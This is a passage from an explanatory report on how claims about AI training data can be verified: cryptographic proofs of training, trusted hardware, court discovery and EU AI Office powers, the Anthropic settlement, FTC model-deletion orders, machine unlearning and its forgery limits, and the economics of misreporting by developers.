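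In the audit stage, someone sends the developer a program that answers a question about the committed data or weights. The developer runs it and publishes the answer with a proof that it is correct. The publisher's program could count the documents that contain distinctive passages from its articles. An answer of zero would establish the content claim without the developer disclosing the data. The training-stage proofs would establish that the proved run used no data outside the committed dataset. Unlike Choi and colleagues' tests, these proofs would rule out even one added article.

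The drawback of these proofs is that they take a long time to generate. For a single image and MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving one training step took between 47.5 and 328 seconds, depending on the numerical precision. Verification took 10 milliseconds. At the highest precision, one pass through a set of 1,020 flower photographs would need about 93 hours of proving if a single machine handled the images one at a time. The precision is worth the extra time, up to a point, because it kept the accuracy of the finished models within 0.7 percentage points of ordinary training.

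Waiwitlikhit and colleagues report that an audit cost as little as $10 for a recommender system and $108 for an image classifier. The $10 audit estimated whether a film ranked lower than a user would expect. The $108 audit compared each of the 1,020 flower photographs with a copyright holder's image and proved that none was too similar. Both figures appear to cover only the audit stage. A proof of the training itself cost at least $282, and an audit that required training the recommender twice cost $8,456.

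These sums are small because the models and datasets are small. At about 10 cents an item, a similar check on a billion items would cost around $100 million, although more efficient methods may exist for text. ZkAudit also allows the developer to start from a public model that somebody else trained. In that case the proofs cover only the developer's further training, so the articles could still have been in the original model's data.

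### The largest model proved so far

These proofs are slow partly because AI chips are built for fast, low-precision arithmetic, while proofs need exact arithmetic on much larger numbers, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) explain in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. To prove one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion parameters, the program allocates about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total. It fits on one graphics processor only because it handles the layers one after another.

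By November 2026, the largest model for which researchers had proved a training step had 13 billion parameters. Liao and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a kind of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices alongside them. Their proof covers one step on one example. Proofs of steps that adjust the whole model have only been done for far smaller models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares earlier systems for proving training, and the largest model among them has 10.1 million parameters.

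| What the developer proves | Largest model | Proving time | Does the proof cover training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A full training step (Kaizen, an earlier system in Liang and colleagues' comparison) | 10.1 million parameters | 882 seconds | Yes |
| A LoRA fine-tuning step (Liao and colleagues) | 13 billion | 249 seconds | Yes, the example used in that step |
| The finished model's loss on chosen text (Liang and colleagues) | 13 billion | 131 seconds | No |

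Xia and colleagues report that the LoRA proof takes about 1,000 times as long as the training step itself. If that ratio held for a whole run, proving a month of training would take 83 years on the same hardware. Fine-tuning is more manageable. Proofs for the 13-billion-parameter model would take nearly six days for 2,000 articles at one step each. Committing to the values involved would add considerably to that, since it took another 554 seconds when Liao and colleagues tested the same model.

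So a developer could plausibly prove how it fine-tuned a model on a small licensed collection, but it can't prove how it originally trained a large language model, which is when the publisher's articles would most likely have been used.

### Proving less

Because proving every step takes so much computation, some researchers have looked for things that take less to prove. These proofs vary a good deal in how much they establish about the data.

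*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) stays closest to the full approach. The developer commits to a manifest that lists each item's source, licence and processing, along with quotas such as a limit on how much of one source the model may see in each pass. It proves each LoRA step and folds the proofs into one certificate of about 4 to 6 megabytes. Each step takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds to prove, and checking the certificate takes less than 200 milliseconds. These times are much shorter than Liao and colleagues', but Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is due to the method.

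*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) describes a proof that omits the training steps. An authority such as a hospital signs a description of an approved dataset. The developer fine-tunes a model on that dataset and commits to the difference between the new weights and the old. For each answer the model gives, the developer proves three main things: that the authority's signature is valid, that the committed difference equals the new weights minus the old, and that certain check values follow correctly from that difference and the signed description.

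Namazi and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 800 biomedical questions. Proving took 1.45 seconds for 32 layers in one of their comparisons and 122 seconds in another. Even the slower time is impressive, but it is hard to see how the proof supports the claim that the model learned from the approved data. A developer could obtain a signed dataset, ignore it, fine-tune on the publisher's articles, and use the resulting weights. The signature would still be valid, and the subtraction and check values would be correct. The formal soundness proof counts using a description that the authority never signed as forgery, but it doesn't cover a developer that obtains one signed dataset and trains on another.

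Liang and colleagues' method might be more useful to the publisher, although they make no claim about the training data. The developer commits to the finished weights. The auditor then picks some text, and the developer proves what loss the model has on it. That is enough for a canary test. If the publisher had planted a random number in its articles, it could ask for proven losses on that number and 999 decoys. Each proof takes 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model, so the test would take about 36 hours. Its false positive rate would be at most one in 1,000.

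That estimate is optimistic because Liang and colleagues added up timings for separate operations, most of them measured on artificial data, instead of timing a complete proof. The developer would also have to show that the committed weights belong to the model it sells. It could do this by proving that individual answers came from those weights, but Xia and colleagues report that an existing system takes about 13 minutes to produce such a proof for a model of this size processing 2,048 tokens.

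### Hardware that vouches for a training run

Proofs based on trusted hardware rely mostly on a chip rather than on mathematics. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor where a program can run without interference from the rest of the computer, or even from its owner. The chip signs a certificate, called an attestation, that identifies the program and its input. For a training run, the certificate could include hashes of the dataset, the training code, the starting weights and the final weights. A search program could then run in the same protected area and report how many of the publisher's articles the dataset contains, without releasing any of the data.

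This is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. It may be the only realistic way to cover the whole training of a large model while keeping the data secret, although the evidence for that is mostly about speed rather than examples of anyone doing it.

In exchange, the publisher has to trust more people. The chip's manufacturer vouches for the key that signs the certificates, so anyone who obtained such a key could certify a run that never took place. The programmers who wrote the protected software may have made mistakes. Whoever runs the data centre has physical access to the machines. Namazi and colleagues note that this kind of hardware is vulnerable to side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing or memory patterns. CipherSteal, an attack cited in *OVIG*, recovers the input data of neural networks that run in protected hardware. This may worry developers more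 than the publisher, since it exposes their data without making the certificate false.

Another option is to have several companies run the same computation and to investigate any differences in their results. Xia and colleagues note that this works as long as at least one of them is honest. For a large training run, though, it would multiply the cost, and every company would need the data.

The certificate also covers only what happened inside the hardware. A developer could train on the articles elsewhere and load the result as its starting weights. The certificate would still be accurate, even though the dataset it names would contain none of the articles. To rule this out, the auditor needs an unbroken series of certificates going back to random starting weights, or to a model whose training data somebody has already checked. Akgül and colleagues argue that trusted hardware alone can't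 settle disputes about which data a developer used, and they recommend combining it with cryptographic proofs and provenance records.

### Data that was wrong before the developer committed to it

Even a good proof starts from a file that the developer chose. In the collection where a volunteer mislabelled 2,000 of the publisher's articles as "MIT", a developer using Akgül and colleagues' scheme would commit to the articles and the label together. It could then prove, correctly, that it trained only on items marked with a permissive licence, but this wouldn't give it permission to use the articles. The commitment would preserve the volunteer's mistake, and nobody could alter it unnoticed. That has some value to the publisher, which could later show exactly which label the developer relied on.

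The developer could also have downloaded the data unlawfully. A hash of a book doesn't show whether the copy was pirated, and a proof that a model was trained on the book is equally valid whether the developer bought or pirated it.

Trusted computing systems can help show where data came from by including an oracle, a component that fetches data from a named website and certifies its source. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, stress that an oracle can't guarantee that the website's data is correct, although a reliable source is often a good sign that it is. In the publisher's case, an oracle could confirm the developer's claim that its news text came from a public web archive, but not that the archive is free of reposted articles.

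Signatures have the same problem. Namazi and colleagues assume that the authority signing the datasets is honest, which may be reasonable for a hospital certifying its own records. Web text has no comparable authority. A publisher could sign its own articles, but the signature would only help identify copies that kept it, and a developer acting in bad faith would remove it.

No proof about a training run shows how the developer processed the data before committing to it. Suppose the developer had another model paraphrase all 10,000 articles, committed to the paraphrases and deleted the originals. The developer could then prove that none of the publisher's text was in the training run. Whether it had "used" the articles would depend on the law and on what it meant by its denial. To discover the paraphrasing, an auditor would need records of how the developer made the dataset, such as the original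 downloads and the instructions to the other model.

Proofs of deletion start from the same kind of commitment and have the same weakness. *zkUnlearner* (2025), for instance, lets a developer prove that it removed the effect of chosen items from a model, but the developer may have kept other copies of the data or other models trained on it.

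## Inspection by courts and regulators, and orders to delete

A developer that refuses an audit may still have to open its files to a court or a regulator. Either may be able to obtain the original downloads, the contracts and staff messages about them.

### Searching OpenAI's training data

In a US lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence on request, in a stage called discovery. A publisher suing a developer could demand documents, send written questions that the developer must answer under oath, and question employees at depositions. It could also ask to search the training data. To reach discovery, the publisher has to file a complaint with enough facts to make copying plausible, such as that its domain appears in a public summary of the training data or that the model reproduced long passages of its text.

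The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, and the New York Daily News and several other papers later brought a similar case. In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data under secure conditions. It gave them two virtual machines, simulated computers running on someone else's hardware. Book authors suing OpenAI in California accepted comparable terms in September 2024. Their reviewers would sign a confidentiality agreement and work in a secure room at the company's San Francisco office, on a computer with no internet connection, and they could not copy the data.

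On 20 November 2024, the newspapers' lawyers wrote to the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching since the start of the month. They said OpenAI's engineers had erased the programs and search results stored on one of the machines on 14 November. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure and file names, so the newspapers couldn't use it to work out where their articles had gone into OpenAI's models. The lawyers had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had asked for, and denied that any files were lost.

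The erased material was the newspapers' own work, so the training data survived. The accident shows how much an inspection depends on the inspected party when it runs the machines. An auditor would normally keep a backup of the results elsewhere, but this is difficult when confidentiality rules forbid taking anything out of the room.

The experts could also search only what OpenAI had provided, so the completeness problem was the same as in a voluntary audit. A court can address it further by ordering the developer to produce emails, storage logs and witnesses.

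### Meta's nine magazine issues

At a hearing in September 2026, copyright plaintiffs pointed out that Meta had disclosed only nine magazine issues from a 17-year period as training material. Law360's *Meta's 'Fanciful' AI Training Disclosures Leave Judge Doubtful* reports that the judge told Meta's lawyer that the chance Meta had used only those nine "seems rather fanciful to me."

A single monthly magazine would publish 204 issues in 17 years. The judge could see that nine was a strange number without a statistical test or access to the data. The judge expressed doubt but did not find that Meta had hidden anything, and there could be an innocent explanation. For example, a search for files labelled with a magazine's title would miss articles that a crawler had collected one web page at a time. A judge who doubts an answer can order the developer to look again, which the reader of a datasheet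 or a public summary can't do.

An order of 19 October 2026 shows how detailed these demands can become. It covers five lawsuits against Meta, several of them about books that the company downloaded from "shadow libraries", websites that offer pirated copies. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), from a site that follows such cases, summarises what Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson told Meta to disclose:

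- everyone who made or approved a decision to obtain a shadow-library dataset containing one plaintiff's works, including group decisions
- who approved downloading by BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users also upload to each other
- what Meta did with downloaded works that it never used for training
- how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted in July 2023

The answers to the first two questions would establish responsibility, which is what Chandrasekaran and colleagues mean by accountability. Testing a finished model could not reveal which manager approved a download. The third question covers works that Meta held but did not train on, which a search of the final training dataset would miss.

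Nobody can search those nine terabytes of deleted data, so the plaintiffs depend on whatever records and memories remain. A developer that deletes unlawfully obtained data may be doing what the data owner wants, but it also destroys the best evidence of what it took. It could avoid this by keeping a list of the files with their hashes, which would let an auditor identify the files later without anyone holding copies.

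Courts can also require senior executives to testify. According to Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits*, a judge rejected Meta's attempt to prevent a deposition of its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in four cases. The plaintiffs argued that he had first-hand knowledge of the company's decisions about developing AI. PayAuthors' *Authors ask for more time to question Meta's corporate witness on torrenting* (2026) reports that authors suing Meta complained that the person it had chosen to speak for it could not answer basic questions. They asked for three more hours with a Meta representative, but Judge Hixson refused.

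### The AI Office's powers

In Europe, the publisher could benefit from an investigation without suing anyone. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has had powers over developers of general-purpose models under four articles of the AI Act:

| Article | What the Commission can do | How it might use this on training data |
|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance | Ask for lists of sources, licences, crawling records or an explanation of a missing public summary |
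| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, with access that can include source code | Test the model for marked or memorised text |
| 93 | Tell the developer to comply with its duties, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Require a corrected public summary |
| 101 | Impose fines | Punish false or missing answers as well as breaches of the underlying duties |

A request under the European Commission's *Article 91* must state its legal basis and purpose, what the developer has to supply and by when, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may answer for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for what they send. A developer that lists three news archives but leaves out a fourth has given an incomplete answer and broken the law, even if everything it wrote about the three is true.

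*Article 92* of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to evaluate a model for compliance only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. The Commission can also evaluate the most powerful models to investigate what the Act calls systemic risks. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed rules, which allow the Commission to request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. The Commission can request all the access that the developer's own employees have, and more. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators were doing.

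That list does not include training data. The regulation covers all the "elements" of a model that the evaluation needs, but a developer could argue that a dataset is used to make a model and is not an element of it. The Commission might have a better case under Article 91, on the plausible but untested argument that a dataset or an index of one counts as information necessary for assessing compliance.

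The law firm Orrick (2024) points out that the AI Act, unlike the EU's laws on digital markets and services, also doesn't directly empower the Commission to interview people, take statements or inspect premises, except when it takes on the powers of a market surveillance authority. The Commission would therefore have more trouble than a US court finding out who approved a download. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures* lists withdrawal and recall of a model among the possible measures, but not an order to delete data.

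### The first information requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents developers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* supports the date. It reported on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers for the first time that week, and quoted Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Later dates in the press seem to come from announcements. Virkkunen posted about the requests the following weekend, and the Commission discussed them publicly on 1 September, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

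More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with EU copyright rules. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data summary or had not answered its informal questions about copyright. Other questions concerned security and how developers reduce the risks of their models. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) quotes a spokesman as saying the requests also covered how companies train their models.

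The requests give the Commission more power than the public summary alone, because it can now follow up on a blank form. If a developer ignores a request, the Commission can send another, and continued silence can lead to a fine. But the requests are only a step before a possible investigation. They also concern whether developers follow the copyright rules in general, and the Commission has ruled out checking for individual works when it reviews summaries. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) reports that the Commission has opened a complaint tool to any person or company, so the publisher could report a suspected violation itself. Whistleblowers, who may know about a dataset that no document mentions, have a separate channel.

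The AI Office may have trouble following up many complaints because its 140 staff deal with much more than copyright. Forty of them work on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

### What compulsion costs

Courts and regulators can compel a developer to produce its actual records, and people who lie about those records risk penalties. For a publisher that suspects a developer of hiding a dataset, this is more useful than any other method described so far, but it is slow. Authors first sued Meta over its book downloads in 2023, and more than three years later the court was still ordering the company to identify who had approved them. By then a developer may have replaced the disputed model several times.

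Searching is also expensive. The newspapers' lawyers and experts, who charge for their time, spent 150 hours searching in less than three weeks before the erasure forced them to repeat some of the work. A large newspaper can pay for that, but for a small publisher with 10,000 articles, the search may cost more than any damages it could win.

The results often stay secret too. Fox supplies Meta with multimedia content for AI training, and PayAuthors' *Fox asks the court to shield its AI training license with Meta* (2026) describes Fox's attempt to keep the terms from authors and publishers. Meta had given them unredacted copies by mistake, and Hixson's October order required them to destroy the copies. Fox has a legitimate interest in secrecy, because competitors would benefit from knowing its prices. But the same rules can prevent one publisher from telling another what it found in a developer's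 dataset, so the second publisher has to investigate from the beginning.

EU investigations are even less open to the publisher. Under the implementing regulation, the developer can see the Commission's file before any fine, though only its outside lawyers and experts can see confidential documents. The regulation gives copyright holders no equivalent right. If the Commission established that a developer had used an undisclosed archive, the publisher might learn little more than the amount of the fine.

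A data owner can question the developer it is suing at length, but it can't easily use the case to audit the whole industry. To challenge Meta's claim that uploading is an unavoidable part of BitTorrent downloads, authors and publishers suing the company wanted OpenAI and Anthropic to reveal how they had torrented books. Van der Sar, in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense*, reports that a magistrate judge refused the request.

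### The Anthropic book settlement

If discovery or an investigation shows that a developer obtained data wrongly, someone has to decide what happens to the data and to the models trained on it. The authors' $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* dealt with the data but not the models.

Anthropic had downloaded more than 7 million copies of books from the shadow libraries LibGen and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, but that this didn't excuse building a library from pirated copies. The parties then settled for about $3,000 a book, and the court gave final approval in July 2026.

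To decide who would be paid, the parties drew up a list of about 480,000 books. A book qualified if it was in the downloaded collections, had a standard identifier such as an ISBN, and its owner had registered the copyright in the US by certain deadlines. The number of downloaded copies was far higher, partly because the collections contained many duplicates and many books without a timely US registration. Anthropic may therefore have had a copy of a book that isn't on the list. The list also doesn't show which books Anthropic used to train models, because the claim was about acquiring and keeping pirated copies.

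Even so, the works list is unusually good evidence for data owners. It names individual works, which the EU's public summary does not, and the plaintiffs' lawyers could check it against Anthropic's records. The list exists because Anthropic faced an imminent trial in which the damages could have been much larger.

The settlement also requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from the two libraries, and any copies made from them, within 30 days of final judgment. Anthropic may keep files it has a legal duty to preserve, for example as evidence in another lawsuit. It doesn't have to delete or retrain any model, so models trained on the files may still retain what they learned from them.

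### Orders to delete models

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has ordered companies to delete models. Lawyers call this "algorithmic disgorgement", by analogy with orders to give up profits made illegally.

Everalbum ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that the company used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, misled some customers about whether the app's facial recognition feature was on, and broke its promise to delete the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's 2021 order required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical descriptions of faces it had made without consent, and any facial recognition models or algorithms developed with users' photos or videos.

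In 2022 the FTC settled a case with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, whose weight-loss app Kurbo had collected information from children as young as eight without proper parental consent. WW paid $1.5 million and had to destroy the data along with any models or algorithms derived from it. Three companies accepted similar terms in 2023: the education company Edmodo, the camera maker Ring, for videos its staff had reviewed unlawfully, and the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, for images from its facial recognition system. In 2024 the FTC extended the remedy to the security company Avast, which had sold records of its users' browsing.

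A remedy like this removes the developer's reason for taking the data. If WW had been required to delete only the children's records, it could have kept whatever its software had learned from them. Destroying the whole model also avoids the hard technical question of how much the wrongly obtained photos influenced it.

An order to delete a model is much easier to impose on a company with one facial recognition system than on the developer of a general-purpose model. If 2,000 of the publisher's articles entered a 10-trillion-token dataset through a mislabelled collection, deleting the model would be out of proportion to the harm, because other people's data and perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars of computing would also have gone into training it. A court would be more likely to award damages or consider ways to remove the articles' influence.

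### Checking that files and models have gone

These orders rely heavily on the company's word. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions to the FTC in a sworn statement, which gives executives a strong reason to be careful but doesn't prove that the files are gone.

A search can't prove that no copy of the data survives, since a contractor might have one on a drive at home. An auditor can still make a deletion claim much more credible. The developer first lists every place where it stored the data, using access logs and backup records. The auditor takes hashes of the files before deletion, watches the deletion or examines its logs, and then searches the remaining storage for matching hashes. If the developer had encrypted the data, it can also destroy every copy of the key, which makes forgotten backups unreadable.

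For a model, the auditor also has to know which other models were developed from it. Suppose the developer trained model A on the publisher's articles, fine-tuned A to make B, and used B's answers to train C. An order covering models "derived from" the articles might cover all three. Only the lineage records would show C's connection to the articles, because its dataset doesn't contain them and its training didn't start from A's weights.

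### Removing data from a model

A developer that wants to keep its model needs to make it behave as if it had never been trained on certain data, which is called machine unlearning. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from the GDPR, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances. For example, someone interviewed by a publisher's reporter might invoke this right.

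**Retraining** is the simplest method. The developer deletes the articles from the dataset, discards the model and trains a new one. The articles have no influence on the new model, except through copies that the developer missed. Retraining a large language model for every erasure request would be impractical.

**Sharded training** reduces the computation needed for retraining. In a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), the developer divides the dataset into non-overlapping shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines the models' answers. To remove an article, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 100 shards, that takes about 1% of the computation of retraining all the models.

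The saving disappears quickly when there is more to remove. If $k$ items are spread at random over $S$ shards, the expected number of shards to retrain is

$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^{k}\right]$$

With 100 shards, removing 100 random articles means retraining the models for about 63 shards, and removing 10,000 means retraining practically all of the models. The developer could avoid this by putting everything from one source in the same shard, although articles reposted on other sites would still end up in other shards. A bigger drawback is that each model learns from only 1% of the data, which can make the combined system worse. The developer also has to choose this design before training, so a court can't order it for a model that already exists.

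**Approximate unlearning** starts from the finished model and changes its weights directly. In one such method, amnesiac machine learning, the developer records the updates that came from particular data and later subtracts them, which is possible because a model's weights are the sum of many small updates. For a model with 13 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, one recorded update takes 26 gigabytes, so 10,000 would take 260 terabytes.

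The subtraction also isn't exact. Training on an article slightly changed the weights from which every later update started, so traces of the article remain in the updates that the developer keeps. Other methods briefly train the model to do badly on the unwanted text. Researchers usually evaluate the resulting model by running membership inference on it or comparing it with a model retrained without the data.

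### Why the final weights cannot prove unlearning

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that this way of judging unlearning rests on a mistaken definition. Researchers had treated a model as unlearned if its weights matched or were close to weights that training without the unwanted data could have produced. But training on two different datasets can produce the same weights.

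Suppose a developer holds two identical copies of an article, one under licence and one scraped without permission, and trains on the scraped copy. The publisher demands that the developer remove it. Training on the licensed copy would have produced exactly the same weights, so under the old definition the developer has already unlearned the scraped copy without doing anything. An auditor can't tell from the weights which copy the developer used.

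The argument also applies to data that isn't identical. Using a form of the transcript forgery described earlier, the developer can replace every batch in its training log that contains one of the publisher's articles and leave the recorded weights unchanged. The new log contains none of the articles and ends at the original model, but it still passes when the auditor re-runs it, within the small error allowed at each step.

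Such replacements are possible because common training methods average the updates from all the examples in a batch. If individual examples' updates to a weight have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of two random batches of 1,000 will typically differ by only about 0.04. A developer can try many batches and pick the one whose average is closest to the original's. Thudi and colleagues prove that suitable replacements exist under assumptions they consider realistic.

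Their argument applies to retraining as well as approximate unlearning. A developer could claim to have retrained the model and submit the altered log as evidence. Proof of learning was designed to stop thieves, who have no genuine log, but the developer already has one and needs to change only the steps that involved the articles.

Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is a property of a procedure, so an auditor has to examine the procedure. The developer must use a method that would remove the data's influence if carried out correctly, and provide evidence of having carried it out. Thudi and colleagues compare unlearning to differential privacy, which is also a property of an algorithm and can't be verified from a particular output.

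### Does the argument hold up?

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Baluta, Nikolić and colleagues, 2023) weakened one part of this argument by deriving conditions under which no other batch could produce exactly the same update. Every checkpoint they sampled met those conditions, including some that the earlier method would have classed as forgeable. The results differ because Thudi and colleagues allow a small error at each step. The 2023 paper found that these errors can grow into visible differences over the rest of a run.

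This helps an auditor with a complete log, who can set a tight tolerance, though real hardware needs some tolerance. Baluta and colleagues' result doesn't help an auditor who has only the final weights, because even if just one dataset could have produced them, the auditor would have no practical way to find out which.

Thudi and colleagues also assumed no restriction on the order of the data. Under the data-order rule proposed by Choi and colleagues, a log with the articles removed would no longer fit the required order. To produce a valid log, the developer would have to retrain, which is what the auditor wants. *zkUnlearner*, the 2025 proposal for cryptographic proofs of unlearning, also includes a defence against forged logs, but it faces the same limits of scale as other proofs about training.

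Experiments on approximate unlearning mostly support the case for looking beyond a model's behaviour. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) took language models that had been altered to forget certain text and stored their weights at lower precision, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the models retained about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge at full precision and about 83% at lower precision. An auditor who questioned only the full-precision version would have greatly underestimated how much knowledge remained.

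A model's outputs can indicate whether it has been through unlearning. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to recognise such models, and reached more than 90% accuracy with prompts related to the forgotten material. This method could expose a developer that claims to have retrained from scratch but only edited its model, though it wouldn't show that the edit had worked.

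Tests on the final model are more useful for disproving a deletion claim than for confirming it. If the publisher's canary still ranks first among a million random numbers, or the model still completes long passages from the articles, something in the training data was not removed. The developer may have missed a repost or lied, and a court could order it to explain which. A test that finds nothing is much weaker evidence of deletion, because the articles may have been used in training and left a trace that later faded or was always too weak to detect.

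A court that wants reliable evidence of unlearning would therefore need to specify the procedure in its order. The developer could commit to the reduced dataset, retrain on it in a sequence derived from that dataset, and let an auditor re-run randomly chosen segments of the training. This would cost at least as much as the original training. The developer might reasonably prefer to pay for a licence, and many data owners would probably accept that.

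## Where legal duties lack a technical check

A court can order one company to follow a detailed procedure, but legislators write rules for every developer at once, mostly in general terms, and leave others to work out how to check compliance. The best checks available today cannot fully verify any of the five claims.

| Claim | Duty that calls for it | Evidence usually offered | Strongest available check | What stays unverified |
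|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin | The EU's public summary; California's AB 2013 | A list or general description of sources | Compare the developer's download records with server logs and archive indexes that others hold | How the text reached the source, for example through reposting |
| Permission | Copyright law, including EU opt-outs; licence terms; data protection law | Licence labels and a copyright policy | Trace a sample of datasets back to the original rights holders | Everything outside the sample, and unsettled questions of law |
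| Content | China's pass marks; Article 10 of the AI Act for high-risk systems | A datasheet or the results of a sample | Let an auditor search the whole dataset | Paraphrases, translations and anything that no list or classifier covers |
| Completeness | The public summary, indirectly, because it has to cover every kind of source | The developer's word, sometimes under oath | For a small model, a cryptographic proof of training; for a large one, re-running parts of the training and questioning staff | A modest amount of extra data in a large training run |
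| Deletion | GDPR erasure requests; settlements and regulators' orders | A sworn statement | For files, a search for matching hashes; for models, retraining that an auditor checks | Copies in storage that nobody listed, and models derived from the old one |

The gap in the completeness row is the most serious because it also weakens the content row. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists two unsolved problems, how to prove that a model was trained on a given dataset and how to prove that it wasn't.

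### Words without numbers

The AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary and, for high-risk systems, "sufficiently representative" data. Compliance with either requirement can't be tested until someone defines how to measure it. The Commission's template does this for the summary by requiring large developers, among other things, to list the top 10% of their crawled domains, but there is no such template yet for representativeness.

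Whether a dataset counts as "sufficiently representative" can depend on how this is measured. Suppose a company trains a hiring system on 100,000 past applications, 4,000 of them from people over 60, and expects this group to make up 12% of future applicants. The dataset fails if each group's share must be within five percentage points of its expected share, because 4% is eight points short. It passes if the requirement is at least 1,000 examples from each group, and an engineer could defend either test.

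Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, turned the Act's technical duties, mainly those for high-risk systems, into 43 automatic checks. Where the Act asks for "appropriate levels" of robustness, they have the company declare a minimum pass rate on a set of hostile test inputs:

$$\tau = \max(\tau_{\text{floor}},\ \tau_{\text{baseline}} - \delta)$$

Here $\tau_{\text{baseline}}$ is the rate claimed in the system's technical documentation, $\delta$ is the largest drop the company says it will tolerate, and $\tau_{\text{floor}}$ is a minimum from a published benchmark or standard. If the company claims 95%, tolerates a drop of three percentage points and uses a floor of 85%, the system has to reach 92%. If the company claims 80%, the system has to reach the 85% floor. A company can therefore lower the threshold, down to the floor, by claiming a lower rate, but anyone who objects to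 the threshold can at least see which number to dispute.

Paul and Nandy's check on the public summary is much weaker. It confirms only that the summary exists and that software can read it, so a summary that left out half the sources would pass. They tried the checks on an advice chatbot that a company had built on somebody else's model. The underlying model's summary passed. They found the data problem in the company's own fine-tuning data, where a third of the 42,000 examples came from a contractor with no documented quality process. The checks reproduced all eight findings of a manual audit in 18 hours of work instead of 72. They are good at finding missing records, but a false record in the right format would pass.

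### Reasons to keep the evidence private

Developers refuse outsiders access to their datasets partly because of cost and trade secrets. Reuel and colleagues point out that access could also reveal that the developer knowingly trained on illegally collected data. A developer in that position has the strongest reason to refuse access and accept a small penalty for doing so.

A Hungarian publisher has faced this problem in the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court. Like Company, which runs several web portals, sued Google, alleging that it trained the models behind its Gemini chatbot on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. The Hungarian court referred four questions, two of them about training, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026).

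The *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advises the Court to reject both training questions as hypothetical. One reason is that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained on the articles. The other is that training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. Szpunar was willing to presume that the chatbot had used the articles in its answers, which are visible to the public in a way that training is not.

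The opinion doesn't bind the Court, and Szpunar still gave provisional views on training. But if the Court follows his advice, it will leave open whether EU law allows training on press articles, partly because it lacks evidence, which Google is in a much better position to supply than Like Company.

### What misreporting is worth

Chandrasekaran and colleagues use their game model to describe such incentives. In their example, a regulator first sets limits, such as a difference of at most 10% in a model's results between groups. A company then commissions two builders to design competing models without seeing each other's work, and picks one of the models. The regulator checks that model and can set a fine in proportion to how far it misses the limit, or a reward if it does better than required. The game then repeats, and the regulator can adjust the limits based on what happened.

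A proportional fine requires a regulator that can measure the shortfall. With a claim such as "we used nothing else", it often can't, so the developer's decision depends on its chance of being caught. If $G$ is the gain from misreporting, $F$ the fine and $q$ the probability of detection, misreporting pays on average when

$$G > qF$$

Suppose a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion gains €30 million by leaving an unlicensed news archive out of its public summary. The maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €300 million, so the break-even point is

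$$q = \frac{30}{300} = 10\%$$

Suppose a developer gains €30 million by misreporting and is fined €300 million if caught. Misreporting is profitable on average if the probability of being caught, $q$, is below 10%. If the AI Office examined 20% of developers and found a hidden archive in 30% of the cases where one existed, $q$ would be 6% and the developer would gain an average of €12 million. Inspection tools that found 60% of hidden archives would raise $q$ to 12%, and the developer would lose an average of €6 million.

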